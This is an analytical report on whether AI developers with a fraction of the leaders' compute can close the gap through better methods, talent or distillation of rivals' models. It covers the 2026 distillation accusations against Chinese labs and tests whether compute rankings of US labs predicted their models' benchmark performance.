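Efficiency gains narrow a compute gap only if they are larger for the follower than for the leader. If both become six times as efficient, a tenfold gap is still tenfold. In April 2026, Epoch AI used this test to assess whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could still compete. It concluded that inventing or copying better methods and training on the leaders' outputs probably could not make up for the whole gap. Only training on outputs seemed to favour the follower strongly.

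Developers with few chips have reasons to be inventive. They must economise, and trying a risky idea takes less compute in a smaller run. DeepSeek, for example, developed a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute and a way to reduce the memory its models need while generating text. But a developer with more chips can test more ideas, and at a larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small runs but fail in large ones. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method with great potential at scale may look unimpressive in the only experiments a small developer can run.

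Developers with more compute have tended to produce the important methods. OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges that these inventions may not have required much compute. The pattern could also partly reflect the researchers these companies attracted. Still, it is evidence against the idea that scarce compute is the main source of important methods.

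### How fast methods spread

Copying is easier than inventing, and it helps to know that something is possible. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and before DeepMind published the details. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. According to hearsay reported by Epoch AI, Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method.

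A follower that copies the leader's methods can match the leader's efficiency but not exceed it. If the leader's methods improve by 6× a year and the follower uses the same methods six months later, the follower is about 2.4 times (√6) less efficient. With a three-month delay, it is about 1.6 times less efficient. Even if the follower learned every method instantly, it would still need time to train a new model, and the original gap in compute would remain.

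Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their methods and release their models. Economists have found that when companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI doubts that an effect of this size would let a developer with a tenth of the compute compete.

This test of efficiency misses that the follower can spend less on experiments and more on final training runs, because others have already ruled out many bad ideas. If the leader divided its R&D budget as OpenAI did and the follower as MiniMax did, a tenfold gap in R&D spending would become about a fourfold gap in spending on final training runs. If the follower instead divided its budget as Z.ai did, the gap would be almost eightfold. This saving belongs in the estimate of training compute, so also counting it as better efficiency would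 count it twice.

### What researchers can make up for

The best evidence on talent comes from salaries. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with about $100,000 to $200,000 for junior researchers at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. This suggests companies with the most chips can also compete better for researchers, although DeepSeek may not need to match American salaries to hire good people in China.

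Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, found that American labs' job advertisements asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and Chinese labs' for 1.6. Part of the gap comes from graduate recruitment, which the Chinese government encourages and which Wu and colleagues count as requiring no experience. Among advertisements that state a number, the Chinese average is 3.4 years. Experience is also a weak measure of ability, and DeepSeek's founder says he hires for ability rather than experience.

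Evidence on where researchers move supports the same conclusion as the evidence on pay. Epoch AI reports that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Researchers carry knowledge in both directions, for example from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, or from universities to the largest labs. The correction depends on the net flow of skill and knowledge, which nobody has measured.

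It is also unclear how much extra researchers can compensate for having fewer chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between staff and compute, which describes how strongly companies shift between the two when their relative prices change. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. An elasticity above 1 means that one input can largely replace the other, while 0 means that extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

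Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so researchers and compute would be good substitutes. But leading models also grew, so each experiment near the frontier needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute by the number of such experiments it could run, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

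The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute at every company. Denain and Wu's figures, described earlier, suggest that experiments cost several times as much as final runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

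Staff growth gives a rough idea of what large hiring drives produce. Staff at leading labs grew about 2.3× to 2.4× a year after late 2022. Tadepalli combines this with a yearly efficiency gain of 2.5× and calculates that each doubling of cumulative research effort made AI about 2.1 times as efficient (95% interval 1.4 to 5.7). The calculation treats staff as the only input to research, although labs were also rapidly adding compute for experiments. It also describes progress across the field, so a single company that doubles its staff should expect a smaller advantage over rivals, who will learn many of its methods. Meta's hiring spree could be a more direct test, but in April 2026 Epoch AI was still waiting to see its results.

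### The case for a small, strong team

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, revived the argument that a shortage of chips leads to better methods. A week earlier, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs...* quotes Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, who argues that Moonshot, a company with roughly 300 employees, built more efficient software because it lacked chips. She thinks a small lab with good judgement can reduce the compute needed to create a frontier model, even if it can't offer that model to many users.

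Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that a very talented small team could make up for much of the shortage through better reinforcement learning, network design and data. He also noted that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, so Moonshot's shortage may have been less severe than it looked.

Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points below the best model of the time. At 9 to 15 index points per tenfold increase in compute, that corresponds to about a 2.2- to 3.8-fold gap in effective compute. If Moonshot had used a tenth of the leader's training compute, its overall efficiency would have been 2.6 to 4.5 times the leader's, including any benefit from training on other companies' models. This advantage is large, but well within the differences between individual models in the 809-model regression.

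Outsiders also tend to notice the small teams that succeed. Many developers have capable researchers but few chips, and most of them never get close to the frontier. Scarcity may well encourage efficient methods without making any particular developer likely to find them. The evidence supports Epoch AI's view that better methods and talent usually leave much of a tenfold gap in place, but it doesn't rule out an exception.

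### Setting the correction and its range

The right correction depends on the question. To estimate whether an actor could now reach a level that leaders reached earlier, an analyst should include the progress that everyone has shared since then. Epoch AI's estimate of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×, is a reasonable starting point because it covers all stages of training. It implies a gain of about 3× after six months (range 1.4× to 7×) and 100× after two years (range 4× to 2,500×). The two-year range is too wide to be of much use. Refitting the relation to recent models helps more than choosing a better annual rate.

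To compare two developers at the same date, the analyst should leave out shared progress and start with an efficiency ratio of 1. The developer factors in the 809-model regression are too uncertain to justify anything else by default. If flagship models vary half as much as models in general, as in the earlier calculation, the 80% range for the ratio between two flagships runs from about a quarter to four times. With a tenfold gap in training compute and 12 index points per tenfold increase, the range looks like this:

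| Follower's efficiency relative to the leader | Effective gap | Index points behind | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 times as high | 2.7× | 5 | 4 |
| Equal | 10× | 12 | 10 |
| 3.7 times as low | 37× | 19 | 16 |

If flagships vary as much as other models do, the 80% range widens to a factor of 14 in either direction, and the follower could be slightly ahead.

The scores of a developer's earlier models are the best evidence for moving the ratio away from 1. Suppose its last model scored 5 points higher than its training compute predicted. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, this implies an efficiency of 10^(5/12), or about 2.6 times the average. Some of that advantage was probably particular to one model, so the analyst might carry over half of it on a logarithmic scale, which gives a ratio of 1.6. Similar results from several models would justify carrying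 over more. High salaries, famous researchers or a clever published method shouldn't raise the ratio further, because the scores of the models they helped produce already include their effects.

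## Correcting for distillation from other actors' models

A developer's past scores reflect everything that made its models better than their training compute would suggest, including any training on the outputs of other companies' models. The gain from this distillation needs its own estimate because, unlike the gain from the developer's own methods, it will continue only if the developer can obtain answers from its rivals' next models, which those rivals can withhold.

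### How distillation works

Distillation involves a stronger model, the teacher, and a weaker one, the student. The student's developer writes many prompts that cover the skills it wants, collects the teacher's answers and discards the bad ones. It then trains the student to make the remaining text more probable. For each token, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln p(token that the teacher wrote)

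Here p is the probability that the student gave to that token. Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant something narrower, in which the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher assigned:

loss = −Σ q(token) × ln p(token)

q is the teacher's probability for each possible token, and the sum covers all of them. If the teacher gave one word a 90% chance and another 8%, the second formula also teaches the student that the other word was a reasonable choice. A developer can use this method with its own models or with open ones that it has downloaded. A company that only sends questions to a rival's service usually gets back just the text.

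The developer then usually adds its own reinforcement learning, and the teacher can be useful there too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that rivals used Claude to write practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer would otherwise need its own model to do the grading.

### Whose chips did the work

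DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, from January 2025, illustrates how little computing the last step needs. R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens, to distil R1 into several Qwen2.5 models, which the Chinese technology company Alibaba had trained and released. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, compared with six for training. For a student with 32 billion parameters, this gives:

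Generating the examples: 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP

Training the student on them once: 6 × 32 × 10^9 × 4 × 10^9 ≈ 8 × 10^20 FLOP

At 30% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could train the student on R1's examples for one pass in three-quarters of an hour. Training R1 itself took about 5,000 times as much compute. The student's reasoning skill depends on R1's training, which ran on DeepSeek's chips, and its general knowledge depends on pre-training that Alibaba paid for. An analyst who counted only the chips used for the last step would therefore expect the student to have almost no capability.

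Leading developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The developer's own compute covers both models, so its chip count needs no correction. A correction is needed only when a developer builds on another actor's model, whether by distilling it or by using an open model directly. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Such a developer gets the benefit of another company's entire pre-training run without having to collect answers from its model.

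### How much compute it saves

The R1 students show that the benefit depends on the skill and on the student's size. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong school students:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
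| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on GPQA, where random guessing gives about 25%. Epoch AI concludes that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. Part of this gain probably comes from reasoning at length, which a developer could also teach through its own reinforcement learning.

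Evidence from broader sets of benchmarks suggests a smaller saving. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means a sixth of the training compute. Olmo 3's training process included more than distillation, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on how much distillation reduced the model's training compute.

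OpenAI's "mini" models are another imperfect comparison. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks. OpenAI also had full access to those larger models, which a rival would not have.

Epoch AI tentatively guesses from this evidence that distillation can shrink a tenfold compute gap several-fold. The guess has a wide range because one example measures tokens, another measures parameters, and neither isolates the effect of distilling a competitor's model.

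The supply of text is unlikely to be the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. The estimate assumes 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, a length suggested by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

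It would also be cheap. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, about 1% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025. Training the 32-billion-parameter student once on those tokens would take 1,000 H100s about 18 hours.

Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so export controls also limit distillation. This is plausible for the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the student model must generate huge numbers of attempts, but much less plausible for training on the collected answers.

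### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had used intermediaries that concealed who was asking. That same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Lawfare notes that Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

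Anthropic later accused Alibaba too, in a letter to two US senators that Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* describes. Using Lambert's figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's counts convert as follows:

| Company | Alleged Claude exchanges | Tokens, at 10,000 per exchange | Multiple of the 4 billion used to distil R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
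| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 9 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 |

SCSP, an American think tank concerned with technological competition, cautions in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's allegations. The figures are also lower bounds and cover different periods. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. But it can see its own traffic, and says that account data led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot.

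The case against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Even so, a count of exchanges can't show how many answers went into training or how much they helped.

The US government made broader accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused actors, mainly Chinese ones, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the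 core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data.

In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1 came out, so it could have contributed only to later versions of these models. The agencies also state that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding assistant for its own software work, so some of its traffic may have been ordinary programming help rather than distillation.

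Chinese officials reject the charges. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. In a July statement, translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*, China's commerce ministry argues that the accusations lack evidence and don't account for how soon Chinese models follow American ones. It also argues that the complaint is a double standard because many US companies have distilled Chinese models.

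In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Chen and Li also object that the advisory contains no evidence. The accused companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February account when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

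Some Western commentators were unsympathetic to Anthropic for a different reason. In *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) notes that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This is relevant to whether Anthropic's complaint is fair, but not to whether distillation took place.

Outside researchers have looked for traces of distillation in models, since a model trained on another's text may overuse the same words and phrases. Epoch AI says such comparisons could mean that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Google's. It is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might be trained on DeepSeek's data.

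### The dispute over Kimi K3

On July 22, 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Kratsios said the US government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. Anthropic's head of public policy thanked him. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called the claims "entirely unfounded". Moonshot had not commented when SiliconANGLE reported the exchange in *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026). The agencies' September advisory repeated the accusation and specified Claude Fable 5.

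Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, doubted that Moonshot had enough time to distil Fable, which had been publicly available only since July 1. He argued that nobody could distil that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks. This is a strong objection to the idea that Fable shaped most of Kimi K3's training, which must have begun much earlier.

The timing objection is weaker if Moonshot added Fable's answers late in training. If Anthropic's figures for Alibaba are right, Alibaba collected about 640,000 exchanges a day between April 22 and June 5. At that rate, Moonshot could have gathered 4 billion tokens in less than a day and 100 billion in 16 days. Training on a few billion tokens takes hours. Two weeks would have left little time for filtering and testing, but enough for Fable's answers to improve some skills of an otherwise finished model. The objection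 doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Anthropic accused Moonshot in February of distilling.

Lambert questions how large the effect is. He thinks distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts to reinforcement learning. If training on a strong model's answers were enough, he argues, anyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by using its outputs, and nobody has. This argument weakens the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development, but distillation could still be a useful supplement. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly calls distillation probably only a partial factor, because Chinese developers publish real innovations that American AI leaders recognise.

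SCSP also warns that benchmark data alone cannot separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. By its approximate reading of Epoch AI's index, the leading Chinese model was about 26 points behind in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap grew during 2025 even though the agencies allege widespread distillation throughout that year, but it might have grown faster without distillation.

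### Why distillation has limits

Distilled models tend to be narrower than their scores suggest, because developers have good reason to collect answers that help on well-known benchmarks. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

The size of the student model also affects how well distillation works. Smaller students of R1 scored lower on every benchmark, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities. So a developer with few chips still has to pre-train a large model or find a suitable open one.

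Reasoning across many kinds of task also usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. The teacher's answers can give the student a better start, but the developer still needs simulated tasks and enough chips to run them.

The student's developer also depends on what the leader makes available. If collecting answers and training on them takes three months, the student will be at least three months behind the leader's released models in the skills it copies, and further behind any models the leader has not released. Leading companies can keep their best models for internal use or sell them only to selected customers. Governments can also restrict access. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

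A student can sometimes outperform a particular teacher. The agencies allege that Chinese companies try to copy the best features of each US model, and a developer that combined the strengths of several teachers could have a better all-round model than any one of them. Its own reinforcement learning might then improve that model further. But beyond that point, the developer would have to run the same kind of experiments as the leader.

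### Countermeasures and their effects

Anthropic announced in February that it had built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, tightened its identity checks and begun sharing information with other developers. It was also working to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. The White House promised in April to share information with American developers, although Lawfare doubted that the plan would deter Chinese labs. The September advisory recommended that US companies subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers.

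In September, Anthropic also disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). This is more than four times the total in the earlier accusations. The increase could reflect better detection, more attempts or both, and the new total leaves out any exchanges that Anthropic missed.

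The clearest sign of an effect on development came in November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month but had not done so. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three to four times its size because of a new design. The evidence for the delay's cause is thin, since it comes from one unnamed person and Z.ai did not comment.

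The effect of the safeguards will now be harder to measure because on November 19 the United States also began to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. The same person expected this rule to delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. If Chinese releases slow over the next year, outsiders will have trouble telling how much of the delay comes from lost chips and how much from lost access to American models.

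The News International also reports, without naming its source, that DeepSeek researchers internally estimated that losing all access to distillation would increase the company's lag behind the leading US models from about 3–6 months to nine. At 14 index points a year, the extra three to six months corresponds to 3.5 to 7 points. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, distillation would therefore be equivalent to multiplying effective compute by about 2 to 4. The sourcing is weak, but the result fits well with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving.

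### Adjusting the estimate

Where an actor has broad access to stronger models, a reasonable starting assumption is that distillation triples its effective compute, with a range from about 1.5 to 6. For an actor with a tenth of the leader's training compute and equally good methods, this changes the estimate as follows:

| Gain from distillation | Effective gap | Index points behind | Months behind, at 14 points a year |
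|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 12 | 10 |
| 1.5× | 6.7× | 10 | 8 |
| 3× | 3.3× | 6 | 5 |
| 6× | 1.7× | 3 | 2 |

An efficiency ratio taken from the developer's past scores already includes the benefit of distillation, so the analyst should not apply this factor on top of it. The factor is useful for an actor with no track record, or when an actor's access to others' models changes. Suppose a developer's scores imply that it is 1.6 times as efficient as the leader, and distillation accounts for a factor of 3. Without distillation, it would be about half as efficient. With a tenth of the leader's compute, its expected lag would grow from about 8 months to 13. The lag would grow gradually, because the developer would keep its existing models and the answers it had already collected.

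For a single skill, the correction can be much larger. Distillation reduced the compute needed for MATH by orders of magnitude, so a small chip count is poor evidence that an actor lacks a capability that released models already have. The count can rule out a training run of a given size on the actor's own chips, but the actor could still have a model that performs as well as one from such a run.

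An estimate of whether an actor could take the lead should exclude all gains from distillation, because a leader has no stronger model to copy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) apply a related distinction to proposals for US developers to slow down. They separate China's own compute, talent and data from capabilities derived from the United States, and ask how a slowdown would change the gap. Chinese developers could keep closing the gap for a while by distilling models already available. After that, their progress would depend on their own research and the chips they could use for it.

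## Testing the method on the leading US labs

Epoch AI has estimated how much compute five American developers had at the end of 2025, and anyone can test the models they have released. Comparing the estimates with the models' performance is therefore a direct check on whether a chip count predicts capability.

### Compute and capability at the end of 2025

The check compares two rankings: one by estimated compute in December 2025 and one by the best model each lab had released by then. The scores come from the September 2026 version of Epoch AI's capability index:

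| Lab | Compute rank | Best model | Index score | Capability rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 3 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | Llama 4 Maverick | 133.0 | 5 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI (then xAI) | 5 | Grok 4 | 146.9 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n labs whose two ranks differ by d, the formula is:

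ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

The squared rank differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of five labs, only five match the compute ranking at least this well: the identical order and the four that swap two adjacent labs. A random order would do as well about 4% of the time.

### The same test in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index has November scores for the top labs. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index in October, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Setting the November scores against the compute ranks of December 2025 gives:

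| Lab | Compute rank, December 2025 | Model | Score | Capability rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 3 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | Muse Wonder | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 5 | Grok 4.6 | 31 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences now add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 give a ρ at least this high, so a random order would do so about 12% of the time.

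The order is uncertain at both ends. Testers disagree about whether Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is better, and swapping OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the correlation to 0.9.

SpaceXAI, at the bottom of the ranking, has released Grok 4.7 as the successor to Grok 4.6. On *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work made by Surge AI, which sells training data, Meta's Muse Wonder scores 6% and Grok 4.7 scores 5%, too close to rank one above the other. If SpaceXAI were ahead of Meta, the correlation would fall to 0.6.

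The result also depends on the month. The compute ranking stays fixed in this comparison, and only the capability ranking changes:

| Date | Index | Capability order | Correlation | Chance of doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Meta | 0.9 | 4% |
| Mid-August 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta | 0.6 | 18% |
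| Early September 2026 | Intelligence Index | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Google | 0.2 | 39% |
| Mid-November 2026 | Intelligence Index | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0.7 | 12% |

Google's rise caused most of the swing in the autumn. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it seventh in early September, behind two Chinese labs and the other four American ones, but third by mid-November. The test would have found almost no relation between chips and capability in September, but a fairly strong one ten weeks later.

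### Why the rankings are a weak test

The five labs had similar amounts of compute. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI and only 1.1 times as much as Google DeepMind. If training compute differed in the same proportions as the fleets, the formula used earlier for reversals would predict about four reversed pairs among the ten pairs of labs. A random order would reverse five on average. The December ranking had one reversed pair and the November ranking had two. Both are fewer than the method predicts, but with only five labs, that could easily be luck.

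The compute ranking isn't certain either. The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost completely, and if Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, the November correlation would be 0.6.

Top rankings also change quickly. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after March 2023, but no later model has led it for even four months. A ranking on any one day therefore partly reflects which lab has just released a model.

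Comparing gaps in points makes better use of the data than comparing ranks. At 12 index points for ten times the compute, and assuming that all five labs train equally efficiently and use the same share of their chips for training, each lab should trail OpenAI by the amount in the second column:

| Lab | Predicted points behind OpenAI | Actual, end of December 2025 | Actual, mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
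| Google DeepMind | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 5.1 | 0.8 ahead |
| Meta | 2.9 | 22.0 | 6.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 5.4 | 8.2 | 5.6 |

The largest predicted gap, 5.4 points, is only slightly wider than the 90% range for GPT-5.2 Pro's score alone (153.0 to 157.2). The compute estimates therefore predict that all five labs should be close together, with no clear order. This was roughly right by August 2026, when every gap was within about four points of its prediction, or three and a half months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The only large error was 22 points, for Meta in December.

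The dates don't match well in either comparison. Labs trained their late 2025 models on the smaller fleets they had earlier that year. By November 2026 their fleets had grown again at different rates.

### How Anthropic's models paid for its chips

Anthropic had about a third less compute than OpenAI in December 2025, but its Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Epoch AI's index the following June. This is only a small failure of the method, which predicted that Anthropic would be 2 points behind, when it was 0.8 points ahead.

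Part of the error came from converting usable compute to training compute. In 2025, R&D took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending but only half of OpenAI's. If the same shares applied to their chips at the end of the year, Anthropic had about 0.71 million H100e for R&D and OpenAI had 0.87 million. Anthropic's shortfall then shrinks from 32% to 18%, and its predicted deficit on the index from 2 points to 1. Better methods may explain the rest of the error, but errors in the index might too, because the 90% range for each company's best score was about six points wide.

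Anthropic's compute then grew much faster than before, largely because its models were selling well. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since passing $1 billion in annualized revenue, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. In April, Anthropic signed multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google and began renting from CoreWeave, and in May it agreed to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

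Capability can increase chip holdings, as well as the other way round. A model that customers find useful brings in revenue and attracts investors, and the company spends much of that money on compute. It also needs more compute for inference as it gains customers. Parekh quotes a New York Times report in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that rapid growth had greatly increased the company's need for computing power.

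OpenAI went through the same sequence earlier. GPT-4 was the best model in the world for most of 2023, yet OpenAI ended that year with only about 103,000 H100e. Its compute grew 17-fold over the next two years.

Skill in the work that companies pay for probably predicts a lab's future chip purchases better than general capability does, because customers don't buy a model for its score on a general index. When Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly in early 2026, its best model was still slightly behind OpenAI's overall. But demand was growing fastest for coding and agents, and coding has been a strength of Anthropic's. In Lee's later comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 trailed GPT-6 Astra by two points overall but led by three in software engineering.

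This feedback can make a chip count look like a better predictor than it is. Suppose Anthropic had overtaken both OpenAI and Google DeepMind in compute by November 2026, with the other labs in the same order as before. The rank correlation for that month would be a perfect 1, partly because Anthropic's earlier models had brought in the money for its chips. Using a chip count from before the models' release reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a company with excellent researchers may have attracted both customers and capital years earlier.

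The direction of causation between chips and capability hardly matters for predicting which lab will lead next year, as long as success continues to bring in chips. But the correlation overstates how much gaining or losing chips would change a lab's capability, because it partly reflects capable labs attracting chips.

Buying chips ahead of demand also has a financial cost. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that investors had become less keen on OpenAI's shares after its heavy spending on compute, while Anthropic had benefited from a reputation for discipline. A lab that buys a large fleet before its models earn enough to pay for it may find it harder to fund the next one.

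### Google's capability between releases

Google owned more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, but its models have only briefly led. Google DeepMind could use only about a third of Google's chips, slightly fewer than OpenAI had, which explains most of this mismatch. Gemini 3 Pro was about as good as we would expect from that smaller number of chips. It took first place on Epoch AI's index on November 18, 2025, and held it for 23 days.

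Google's rank changed during 2026 for a different reason. After Gemini 3.1 Pro in February, the only Google models that Epoch AI added to its index through mid-August were from the smaller, cheaper Flash, Flash-Lite and Gemma lines, while Google's competitors released flagships. Gemini 3.7 Flash still scored 2.5 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Google had fallen well behind the leaders.

In October, Artificial Analysis gave the new Gemini 4 Argon a score of 50, behind five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 4 Carbon reached 60 a few weeks later, and Gemini 4 Neon followed in November. Kan and colleagues called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

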